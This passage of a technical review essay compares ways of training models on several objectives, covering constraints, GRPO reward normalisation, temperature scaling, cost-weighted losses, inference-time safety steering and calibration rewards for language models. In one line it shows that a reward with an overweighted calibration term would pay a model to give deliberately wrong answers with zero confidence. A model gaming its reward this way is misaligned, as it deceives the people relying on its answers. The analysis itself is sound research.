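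Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as a game in which the model is trained to minimise the objective and the multipliers are adjusted to maximise it. In harder games, where the maximising side may have several local peaks, they prevent cycling by penalising large moves by either side from its last position. Their only test on a language model used a different, simpler algorithm and a model with 70 million parameters, so it is weak evidence about training at scale.

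A limit may also be impossible to meet. If harm had to be at most 0.01, none of A, B and C would qualify, but a weighted sum would still return one of them. A multiplier would keep rising until the prediction loss hardly mattered, which Ramirez and colleagues regard as a useful warning sign. The mathematical guarantee that Liu, Wu and colleagues rely on requires some policy that is strictly inside every limit at once. Limits on calibration, harm and invariance may each be achievable alone but not together. In that case, "No Solution Found" is a better outcome than a model that breaks one of the limits without warning.

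The most serious objection is that nearly all of these limits apply to an average. Pandit and colleagues criticise Safe RLHF for this, but their own limit also applies to the average cost. They say that enforcing it on every reply would make training depend on the single worst reply, which they expect to be brittle. Chittepu and colleagues' strict training limit does account for the spread of costs, but its purpose is to allow for sampling error. With the standard formula, the multiple of the standard deviation shrinks from 0.17 with 100 replies to 0.016 with 10,000. With plenty of data, the limit therefore gives almost no protection against rare disasters.

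Developers can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for different kinds of harm or groups of users, each with its own multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work that enforced fairness limits across 100 subgroups. But each extra limit requires enough data to measure it, and a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new cases. Penalties have the same weakness, but with a stated limit, developers can at least check whether the model meets it on held-out data.

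### How normalising rewards can undo the weights

Another problem in reinforcement learning is that the algorithm may change the weights after the developer has chosen them. Developers usually combine several rewards by multiplying each by its weight and adding them up, then give the total to GRPO. The standard version of GRPO normalises this total by the group's average and standard deviation.

Suppose a model gives four correct answers to a question, one of which is harmful, and the harm penalty has a weight of 0.01. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, which GRPO normalises to +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. A weight of 1 would give the same normalised values. On any question where only one reward term varies between answers, its weight cancels out.

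When several rewards vary, the ones that vary most dominate. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn sheet music into programs, notes that this can happen even when other rewards have substantial weight.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation loses information. Suppose a question has two answers, each scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues also did, gives advantages of 0.5 and 1.0 and keeps the weights intact. But when Liu, Dong and colleagues left it out on a task where a model had to call software tools correctly and in the right format, the model learned to make correct calls and failed to learn the format.

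Their repair is to normalise each reward separately and only then apply the weights:

advantage = Σ wₖ · (reward k − its group average) / its group standard deviation

A final step rescales the results over the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example with one harmful answer, the correctness reward doesn't vary, so it contributes nothing. The harm penalty keeps its chosen weight and contributes 0.01 times its normalised value.

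*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners, points out that separate normalisation can also distinguish between answers with equal totals. Suppose two of four answers earn only the first reward, a third earns only the second, and the last earns neither. The first three have the same total, so GRPO treats them alike. Separate normalisation gives +0.37 to each of the two answers that earned the first reward and +0.63 to the one that earned the second, rarer reward.

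Normalising each reward separately doesn't always help. Liu, Dong and colleagues say that their method gives non-zero advantages for three answers where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, the advantages are all zero, because the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which cancel exactly.

In their experiments, the method consistently did better than GRPO. On the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on both correctness and format over five runs. On mathematics problems with a limit on length, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps, while their method's kept rising. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another. None of these experiments included a calibration or harm term.

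Dividing the harm penalty by its standard deviation removes information about how severe the harm is. If one of two answers has a harm score of 0 and the other a score of 0.01, the normalised penalties are the same as if the second score were 100.

For calibration, the method can push the weight past a safe level. Damani and colleagues give the Brier score a weight of 1, which is already the largest safe weight. In the earlier example of four answers, the standard deviation is 0.58 for correctness and 0.37 for the Brier score, so normalising them separately raises the effective weight on the Brier score to 1.57. At that weight, the model would get more reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence whenever its chance of being right is below 36%.

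Separate normalisation also doesn't stop one reward from compensating for another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents to act as caregivers, argues that a conversation with a goal score of 8 and a safety violation could get a higher advantage than a safe one with a goal score of 5. Changing the weights may not fix this. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrates on the easier one even if its weight is low.

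They count the easy reward only if the important one reaches a threshold. In their tests this improved results on the important goal more than a larger weight did. For the caregivers, the goal score would count only if the conversation is safe, so the unsafe conversation would get 0 for its goal instead of 8. This in effect sets a limit on each answer instead of on the average. But if none of the sampled answers reaches the threshold, the conditional reward is zero for all of them, and the model learns nothing from it on that question.

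## Training on prediction alone and correcting afterwards

A developer can train a model on the prediction loss alone and correct for confidence or harm afterwards. This avoids having to choose penalty weights or deal with oscillating multipliers and conflicting gradients. The case for this approach is strongest for classifiers. A proper loss already rewards calibration, one parameter fitted after training corrects much of the remaining overconfidence, and a decision threshold can account for how serious each type of error is. If the seriousness of an error changes, a hospital, for example, can move the threshold without retraining the model.

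### Temperature scaling

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. It divides the finished model's raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples held out from training. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Changing T doesn't affect which class has the highest score, so accuracy cannot change.

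In the earlier example of a network that was right 90% of the time, doubling the raw scores raised its confidence from 90% to 98.8%. A temperature of 2 undoes this exactly. Real networks are rarely overconfident in such a uniform way. Forecaster C is an example, if we change its forecast for the low-risk half from 0% to 1%, since no temperature can move a forecast of exactly zero. Its forecasts are then 1% and 60%, where the true risks are 10% and 50%. A temperature of 2.09 corrects the 1% to 10% but lowers the 60% only to 55%, which reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.095 to 0.024. Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the scores, could correct both forecasts.

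On the medical images that Liang, Zhang and colleagues tested, temperature scaling achieved almost 90% of the reduction in ECE that their calibration penalty did. It is less reliable when the new cases differ from the examples used to choose the temperature. Correcting the outputs gave only about half as much gain as retraining on Wald and colleagues' tumour slides from an unseen hospital.

### Why a low loss implies calibration

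The Brier score's two parts explain why a separate calibration term may be unnecessary. Imagine that someone may relabel a model's forecasts, replacing every 60% with 50% for example, but may not look at the patients again. The best relabelling replaces each forecast p with the observed frequency c among the cases that received it. This lowers the Brier score by the average of (p − c)² and changes nothing else. ECE, computed without bins, is the average of |p − c|, which is never more than the square root of that reduction:

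ECE ≤ √(largest fall in the Brier score from relabelling)

The best relabelling lowers the original forecaster C's Brier score by 0.01, and C's ECE is the square root of that, 0.10. If no relabelling can lower a model's Brier score by more than 0.0001, its ECE is at most 0.01.

A large network can do the relabelling itself with a few extra units near its output. If training has brought its loss close to the lowest it can reach, relabelling can reduce the loss only slightly, so the network must be nearly calibrated. A simpler model may lack the extra units. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that the logistic regression with the lowest loss need not be calibrated.

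The argument applies to the loss on the whole population, but a network that has memorised its training examples can have a loss far above the minimum on new cases. Temperature scaling relabels the network's outputs using one adjustable number, and fitting that number on held-out data removes some of this excess loss.

### Calibration within groups

Forecaster A has an ECE of zero because it tells everyone 30%, yet its forecasts are 20 points too high for the low-risk half of patients and 20 points too low for the rest. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that rules this out. It requires, for every test c in some large collection,

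| average of c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x)) | ≤ γ

where x is the patient, f(x) the forecast and y the outcome. Each test gives every patient a number between −1 and 1. If c is 1 for the low-risk half and 0 for everyone else, the left side is 0.10 for forecaster A, so A fails whenever γ is smaller than that.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for all but a limited number of values of n, minimising squared loss over neural networks with n units is enough to approximately pass every test that a network with k units can compute. If a network fails a test by more than γ, adding a suitable multiple of that test to its forecasts lowers the squared loss by more than γ², and the enlarged network needs only about k more units. The lowest achievable loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so the extra units can lower it by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. At every other size,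 a network whose loss is within ε of the lowest for that size fails no test by more than √(α + ε).

With tests of 100 units, a γ of 0.1 and the loss at its minimum, the theorem excludes at most 10,200 network sizes, about 1% of the sizes up to a million units. With a γ of 0.01 it could exclude 1.02 million, so it guarantees nothing for any particular network of up to a million units. A small penalty on network size avoids the excluded sizes.

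The condition is also weak for small groups. If a group contains 5% of patients, a γ of 0.01 still permits forecasts for that group that average 20 percentage points too high. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that training automatically produces fairness, because their theorem describes the best networks of each size, not the ones that gradient training finds.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, offer a way to check a particular model for calibration failures. A forecast of p implies an expected squared loss of p(1 − p), which for forecaster A is 0.21 on every patient. A second model, trained to predict A's loss from the patients' features, would predict 0.13 for the low-risk half and 0.29 for the high-risk half. Gollakota and colleagues prove that whenever the second model predicts the loss better than p(1 − p) does, the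 first model is miscalibrated, either overall or within a group, and that the gap between the two estimates indicates where. In their experiments, the second model's advantage grew with the first model's multicalibration error.

The check cannot detect errors in forecasts of 50%, because the squared loss is then 0.25 whatever the outcome, so they suggest repeating it with other losses. The check can also find problems that the original developer could not have seen. For example, a hospital that combines an X-ray model's forecasts with patients' medical histories may discover groups for whom the forecasts are wrong, and can correct those forecasts without the original training data.

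### Costs in the decision rule

Once the probabilities are calibrated, the decision threshold can account for how harmful each kind of error is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) argues for accounting for harm at this stage, because safety policies, regulations and priorities change and users of the same model have different needs. If a false alarm does harm f and a miss does harm m, the treatment threshold is f/(f + m), and only the threshold has to change when f or m changes.

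With more than two classes, the system calculates the expected loss of each possible decision and chooses the lowest, instead of applying a single threshold. Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 2% chance of pneumonia, an 18% chance of another infection and an 80% chance of being healthy. If recognising pneumonia is worth 99 times as much as recognising either of the others, the weighted scores are 1.98, 0.18 and 0.80, and the system should report pneumonia. At 20 times as much, pneumonia scores 0.40 and the system should report a healthy patient. The losses can also depend on which two diseases the model confuses, since some mistakes don't change the treatment.

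### Weighted training against later reweighting

Autor and colleagues tested whether it is better to include such weights in training or apply them afterwards. They trained one version of each model on cross-entropy with one class weighted 99 to 1, and the other on ordinary cross-entropy. They then adjusted the second version's probabilities using the formula that gives the best report under the weighted loss, and scored both versions on that loss.

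For the medical test, they used 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and a 121-layer network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They trained it for 40 passes through the data and emphasised four diseases in turn. They also tried weighting every class by the inverse of its frequency. For the other test, they fine-tuned a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They emphasised the hardest class in each set, cats and maple trees, because the model was already nearly perfect on the others. They scaled the loss weights so that a model that predicted only the class frequencies would start with the same loss under both methods, and ran each experiment five times.

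The table gives averages over the five runs. Classification utility weights each correct final answer by its class, so higher is better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weighted training | Weighted loss, reweighted later | Utility, weighted training | Utility, reweighted later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
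| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Reweighting later gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven rows, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every row except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. Final decisions improved much less, and not at all for cardiomegaly and infiltration, partly because a decision changes only when a probability crosses a boundary. The utility figures for pneumonia are also noisy because only about 0.3% of the X-rays show it, or roughly 55 in the test set.

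The reweighting step is essential. When Autor and colleagues used the ordinary model's probabilities without it, that model did worse than weighted training.

For each run, they reported the point in training that gave the best result on the test data, which nobody could do in practice. This makes both methods look better than they would in use, and could favour the one whose results fluctuate more. It can't explain the pneumonia result, where reweighting after training had the lower loss after every pass and in every run, but it makes the small differences in utility less certain. Autor and colleagues released the study as a working paper, without peer review.

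Earlier work found smaller differences. Autor and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that using the costs in the final decision matters more than whether they are also used in training. Three of the four authors had previously studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found effects in the same direction that were too small to matter much. Autor and colleagues suspect that the damage from weighting increases with the number of classes.

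### How weights could weaken learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a model learns from what it reports. A weight of 99 makes the model's reports right for someone who cares that much about pneumonia. But it also pushes most reports close to 100%, so the loss changes little when the model learns to distinguish patients better.

If half of the patients in a group have a 20% risk and the other half a 50% risk, learning to tell the two halves apart lowers the average loss by 7.8% under ordinary cross-entropy. Under the weighted loss, the best reports for the two halves are 96% and 99%, and telling the halves apart lowers the average loss by only 4.6%. Raising all the weights together wouldn't help, because developers would normally lower the learning rate to compensate.

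However, Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities. Gans gives a formula for the size of the effect. Near a true risk q, the weighted loss rewards a small improvement in knowledge

w₀w₁ / ((1 − q)w₀ + q·w₁)

times as much as the ordinary loss does, where w₁ is the weight on sick patients and w₀ the weight on healthy ones. In a two-class version of the pneumonia task, with 0.3% of patients ill and the weights scaled as Autor and colleagues scale them, w₁ is about 1.17 and w₀ about 0.012. The reward for learning is then only 6% as large at a risk of 20%, and 59% as large at a risk of 1%. It is larger than under the ordinary loss only at risks below about 0.17%, and there by at most 17%. In this version, the weights therefore weaken the incentive to learn at almost every level of risk, as Autor and colleagues argue.

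Noise is another possible explanation. The training set contains only about 190 pneumonia images, and weighting them by 99 gives their peculiarities far more influence on the network. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from statistics, that unweighted estimates are more precise when all observations are equally noisy. They reject it because, if it were right, the ordinary model would do better even without reweighting. That isn't a strong reason, because the weights change which probabilities a model should output, so uncorrected probabilities would score badly on the weighted loss however much the model had learned.

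The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that reweighting after training works than of why it works. They also tested only one very large weight on single classes, and only one network for each kind of image. A hospital that considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm can't infer from them that weighted training would hurt.

### When a model can't learn everything

Gans proves a more general version of the incentive argument. He treats training as a choice of how far to spread a model's forecasts around the base rate, where a wider spread carries more information but is harder to learn. If weighting the loss by costs makes a wider spread less valuable, training on it produces forecasts that are closer together. Those forecasts are no better for any decision, and may be worse.

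For example, suppose a false alarm does 2 units of harm and a miss does 3, so the treatment threshold is 40%. Forecaster B gives half of the patients a 10% risk and the other half a 50% risk. Treating the second half results in an average harm of 0.65. If a model trained with weights learned only enough to support forecasts of 22% and 38%, the hospital would treat nobody, and the average harm would be 0.90. Changing the threshold later could not recover the distinction the model failed to learn.

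The theorem depends on two assumptions that may fail. The first is that the weights make information less valuable. Gans notes that this needs checking whenever a weight exceeds 1, as one does in the two-class pneumonia calculation. The second is that the forecasts from the two kinds of training differ only in how informative they are, with one set at least as informative as the other for every purpose.

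This second assumption fails in the earlier example of a small network that can recognise only one of two signs of pneumonia. Neither sign is more informative for every decision, and reweighting afterwards cannot recover the sign that the network doesn't learn to recognise under ordinary cross-entropy, so weighted training is better in this case.

This is the best reply to Autor and colleagues, but so far it rests on an invented example. It should matter most for small models, or for tasks where the knowledge needed depends heavily on how harmful each kind of error is. The networks Autor and colleagues used had already learned general visual features from large collections of photographs, which probably left less need to choose between signs. Repeating their experiment with networks of several sizes would test this.

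Gans also considers users who do not apply the right threshold. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists often overrode confident AI forecasts with their own less accurate judgements, even though they had been told the forecasts were well calibrated. If reading probabilities takes too much attention, a less informative tool that only recommends an action may lead to better decisions. But a hospital can get the same benefit by training on the ordinary loss and having software apply the threshold. Gans accepts this too, so the problem is a reason to change what doctors see but only a weak reason to change the loss.

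### Text and actions

A chest X-ray model gives one probability for each disease, so developers can change the threshold for reporting a disease after training. They can't correct a language model's harmful replies this way, because the model assigns a probability to each token, and none of these is the probability that the whole reply is harmful.

Developers can add a separate classifier that estimates this probability for a finished reply. Gans describes systems that use such a score to decide whether to show a reply, refuse, try again or pass the case to a person. The usual reasoning supports training the classifier on an ordinary proper loss and setting the threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. If showing a harmful reply is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the system should block any reply with a risk above 1%. A similar classifier can estimate whether a reasoning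 model's answer is right.

Thresholds work less well for an agent, a model that takes a series of actions. If each action has an independent 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, each falls below a 1% threshold, but a task with 100 such actions has a 39% chance of causing serious harm at least once. The classifier would have to evaluate the whole plan, including actions the model has not chosen yet.

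Filtering also can't produce a good reply that the model almost never writes. If one reply in 1,000 is both helpful and safe, a system that samples 16 replies has a 1.6% chance of getting one. Training can make such replies common. Gans proves that training a language model on a reward improves its results if the reward is accurate and the goal stays fixed. If the goal may change, strong training towards one mix of helpfulness and harmlessness can do worse than leaving the model unchanged and choosing among its replies afterwards. But his comparison assumes a system that always finds the best of all possible replies, whereas a real system chooses from a few samples.

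### Trading reward against harm during generation

The simplest way to choose afterwards is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N replies to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. As in training, the score can be r − λc, where r measures helpfulness, c measures harm and λ is the weight on harm. Changing λ doesn't require retraining, but someone still has to choose it.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate λ from a limit on average cost. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and works as follows:

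1. Sample several replies to each of a small set of prompts, and score every reply for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, give each reply a weight of e^((r − λc)/β), where a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. Rescale the weights for each prompt to add up to 1.
3. Calculate the average cost with these weights. Raise λ if it is above the limit, lower λ if it is below, and repeat until the two match.

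The average cost never rises as λ increases, so repeatedly halving the search range quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. If λ = 0 already meets it, no penalty is needed.

Take a prompt with two equally common replies, one with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, the other with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Let β be 1 and the limit on average cost be zero. At λ = 0, the more helpful reply gets 73% of the weight and the average cost is 0.46, which exceeds the limit. At λ = 1, the weights are reversed and the average cost is −0.46, which is lower than the limit requires. At λ = 0.5, both replies score 1.5, so they get equal weight and the average cost is zero.

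This calculation assumes that the system picks replies at random in proportion to their weights. Best-of-N always picks the reply with the top score, so its average cost may differ, and developers should check it on new prompts. Chittepu and colleagues did so for models from the Llama and Qwen families with 3 billion parameters. Smaller values of λ broke the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calculated value met the limit and was close to the smallest value that would.

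They also compared LARA with Safe RLHF and with SafeDPO, a version of DPO that accounts for safety, on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a set of safety-related questions. Separate reward and cost models scored the replies. For Llama, best-of-N with the calculated λ of 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Leaving out the penalty made the replies very harmful, while raising λ to 2.0 made them less helpful and only a little safer. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

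When GPT-4o-mini graded the same replies, Safe RLHF was again best, but changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishes helpfulness from harmlessness. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This may be right, but it doesn't show that the reward and cost models are more accurate. Those models and the scores that LARA uses to select replies were trained on similar kinds of preference data, so they may share errors, and human graders would be a better check.

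Other methods apply the score at every token rather than to a finished reply. They add a multiple of r − λc to the log-probability of each possible next token, so the system has to score a reply from its opening words. ARGS does this with a reward model built for complete replies. PARGS trains one on partial replies, but assumes that every opening should get the same score as the reply it came from. CD-Q trains a model to predict the final reward from the opening, and did best of the three when GPT-4o-mini was the grader. By the other grading, all three were less helpful than the model without steering. With these methods, LARA's λ also no longer corresponds exactly to the cost limit, because calculating the right probability for the next token would require averaging over every possible continuation.

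Correcting during generation also has drawbacks. Best-of-N multiplies the computation for every reply by N. LARA's limit, like most limits used in training, covers only the average cost. The λ that suits one set of prompts may also be too low for another. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values, but they haven't proved that this is enough.

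### An experiment for language models

Safe RLHF's lead over LARA doesn't show that harm belongs in training. Safe RLHF trained its model on both helpfulness and harm, whereas LARA steered a model that had only learned to imitate example replies. The missing comparison is with a model trained on helpfulness alone, where harm is considered only when the system selects a reply.

A fair test would start with identical copies of one model. One group would train on r − λc, and the other on r alone, with LARA or a similar method choosing among its replies. Both groups would use the same cost model and have to meet the same limit on harm, and the extra sampling would count towards the second group's computing budget. Researchers would choose all settings on validation prompts, run each version several times, and have people grade the replies to a separate set of test prompts.

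The experiment should vary the size of the model and the severity of the harm. If Autor and colleagues' explanation carries over to text, the models trained on helpfulness alone should do better, by a margin that grows with the weight on harm. If limited capacity matters more, training on harm should help the smallest models most. The test prompts should include some for which acceptable replies are rare before training, because selection has the fewest to choose from there. Finally, changing the limit after training, without retraining the model, would show how much helpfulness each approach loses.

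## Whether calibration costs accuracy

Several groups have already run much of the comparison for calibration that is missing for harm. They trained language models with a right-or-wrong reward, with RLCR's combined reward for correctness and calibration, and with methods that keep those two signals separate. They disagree about whether training for calibration reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues say that RLCR's calibration term comes "at no cost in accuracy". In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (ICML 2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions, so training has to separate them.

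### How DCPO separates the signals

Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence as a number. The tokens before the marker learn only from whether the answer is right. The tokens after it learn only from a confidence reward, −|c − target|, where c is the stated confidence and

target = ½ · (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong) + ½ · (share of the group's answers that are right)

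GRPO normalises the two rewards separately within the group, so each response gets two advantages. DCPO then uses a mask to apply each advantage to different tokens, although both still update the same network. Gradient surgery instead edits the gradients when they conflict.

The table applies this to the four invented answers used earlier to explain RLCR.

| Answer | Confidence | Target | Confidence reward | Advantage for reasoning and answer | Advantage for confidence |
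|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 75% | −0.15 | +1.00 | +0.43 |
| Right | 60% | 75% | −0.15 | +1.00 | +0.43 |
| Wrong | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −1.00 | +0.85 |
| Wrong | 90% | 25% | −0.65 | −1.00 | −1.71 |

When a model gives a wrong answer with 30% confidence, DCPO makes the reasoning less likely and the 30% confidence statement more likely. RLCR gives the whole response a single below-average reward, which makes both less likely.

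### The proof of a conflict

Take one question, and let a be the model's accuracy over many responses and c its average confidence. The model is overconfident, so c is greater than a. Ma and colleagues compare the change to the model that raises accuracy fastest with the change that lowers the calibration loss fastest. Their measure of agreement is an inner product, which is negative when the two changes work against each other. They assume that right answers come with higher confidence on average than wrong ones, and derive

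agreement = −(slope of the loss as c rises) × covariance of correctness and confidence

For an overconfident model, the slope is positive, so the agreement is negative. Intuitively, a model can lower its average confidence by giving fewer of its confident answers, which are more often right.

However, the gradient in this proof holds accuracy fixed. The loss compares c with a, and a moves too when the model changes. With squared error, (c − a)², and both quantities free to move, the result is

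agreement = 2(c − a) × (variance of correctness − covariance of correctness and confidence)

The covariance equals the variance multiplied by the difference between the average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. That difference cannot exceed 1, so the covariance never exceeds the variance. They are equal only if the model's confidence is 100% in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one, and such a model is not overconfident. The two changes therefore agree for any overconfident model that gets the question right sometimes but not always.

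Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and its confidence is 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 84%, which is 44 points above its accuracy. If its accuracy rises to 50% and those two confidence levels stay the same, the gap shrinks to 35 points, because accuracy has risen by 10 points and average confidence by only 1.

Both formulas assume a model that can change the probability of each response independently, which a real network can do only roughly. They also describe a loss on averages, whereas RLCR scores each response by itself. For a response with confidence c, being right improves the Brier term by

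c² − (1 − c)² = 2c − 1

At confidence c, the Brier term gives a right answer 2c − 1 more than a wrong one. It therefore favours right answers above 50% confidence and wrong answers below it, almost the reverse of what the proof suggests. Adding the correctness reward of 1 raises the difference to 2c, which is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%. RLCR never rewards a wrong answer over a right one given with the same confidence, but once the model has learned to give low confidence on hard questions, it gains little extra reward for solving them. Under DCPO, a right answer is worth the same at any confidence.

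This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' theorem that a model earns the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that likelihood as its confidence. The theorem identifies the best response, but a short training run may stop well before the model learns to give it.

Some researchers who observe a conflict between accuracy and calibration still prefer a joint objective. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that under GRPO, a model's confidence becomes worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as accuracy improves. It proposes calculating the advantage in a different way, which is meant to improve accuracy and calibration together.

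### What the confidence reward teaches

DCPO's confidence reward is flawed because, like CATTO's loss, it uses the distance between the reported confidence and a single 0-or-1 outcome. If an answer's probability of being right is below one half, the model minimizes the expected distance by reporting 0%. If the probability is above one half, it does so by reporting 100%.

Mixing in the group's accuracy halves the exaggeration. Suppose the model gets a question right 30% of the time, cannot tell which of its answers are right, and the group's accuracy is also 30%. The target is then 65% for right answers and 15% for wrong ones. The model minimizes its average distance from the target by stating the more common one, 15%. If both accuracies are 70%, it does best to state 85%.

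Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest confidence, but their proof requires a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error is not one. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. Squaring the distance would fix this problem, because the mixed target averages p and squared error is lowest at the average.

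Using only the group's accuracy as the target would also remove the exaggeration, but every answer to a question would then get the same target. That version had an ECE of 0.209 over five mathematics tests, compared with 0.128 for the half-and-half mixture and 0.138 for single outcomes alone.

### Results on Qwen3-8B

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, sampling eight answers per question. They tested it on MATH-500, two years of the AIME competition and two years of the easier AMC. When they didn't ask the model for its confidence, they instead used the probability it gave to its whole response. CCGSPG, another combined method, adjusts GRPO according to the model's own token probabilities.

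| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | ECE | Five-test accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for confidence | 25.8% | 0.534 | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 40.0% | 0.515 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, not asked | 42.5% | 0.370 | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO with classifier | 42.5% | 0.363 | 60.4% | 0.271 |
| RLCR | 32.8% | 0.224 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| CCGSPG | 38.3% | 0.337 | 57.6% | 0.230 |
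| DCPO | 41.6% | 0.188 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO had the lowest average ECE and about the same accuracy as plain GRPO. The pattern was similar on three programming tests, where accuracy averaged 51.4% for GRPO, 48.2% for RLCR and 51.5% for DCPO. On the five mathematics tests with the larger Qwen3-14B, accuracy averaged 64.3% for GRPO, 59.8% for RLCR and 64.5% for DCPO.

How much accuracy RLCR loses depends on the baseline. It scores 3.9 points below GRPO when GRPO is not asked for a confidence, but only 0.9 points below when it is. Asking for a confidence lowers GRPO's score by 3 points, perhaps because the model was never trained to give one. Damani and colleagues also asked their baseline for a confidence it had not been trained to give, and they too found a loss of 0.9 points, on HotpotQA. The 0.9-point loss is the fair measure if the model itself must state a confidence, but if the confidence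 can come from another source, the 3.9-point loss is the relevant one.

The AIME scores are also very imprecise. Each competition has 30 questions, and the model answered each four times, so the 7.2-point difference between RLCR and GRPO with stated confidence is about nine answers out of 120. Even if the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 6 points. (A score of 32.8% is not possible with 120 answers, so the sampling must have differed slightly from the description.) The AIME and AMC tests make up four fifths of the five-test average but have only 145 questions in total. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, which are easier, RLCR and DCPO both scored 90.2%. This may be because RLCR mainly weakens learning on hard problems, or because the differences on the harder tests are noise.

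Ma and colleagues removed separation from DCPO and kept the rest. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. In principle, this is the best evidence for separation, but the ECE is nearly twice RLCR's, which suggests that this version is a poor example of combined training. If it simply added the two rewards, the absolute-error term would have weakened the incentive to answer correctly. For a question with a 30% chance of success, the best expected reward would be about 0.15, half of what the right-or-wrong reward alone gives.

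If the confidence reward reaches only the confidence tokens, changing the confidence target should not affect accuracy. Yet in another of their results, accuracy ranged from 58.7% with single outcomes to 61.1% with a target that gave the group's accuracy a weight of 75%. The separation may be incomplete, with confidence updates altering the reasoning through the shared parameters, or differences of this size may arise by chance.

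### Other comparisons from 2026

Three other groups have since repeated RLCR, and one of them also repeated DCPO. The rows use different test questions, so results are comparable only within a row.

| Comparison | Model | Right-or-wrong reward | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ni, Bi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
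| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | not tested |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | not tested |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | not tested |
| Tan and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7% | 65.0% | not tested |

RLCR lost 0.6, 3.9 or 9.9 points of accuracy on Qwen3-8B, depending on who ran it. A spread this large suggests that the set-ups differed, which makes it hard to attribute the loss to the calibration term itself.

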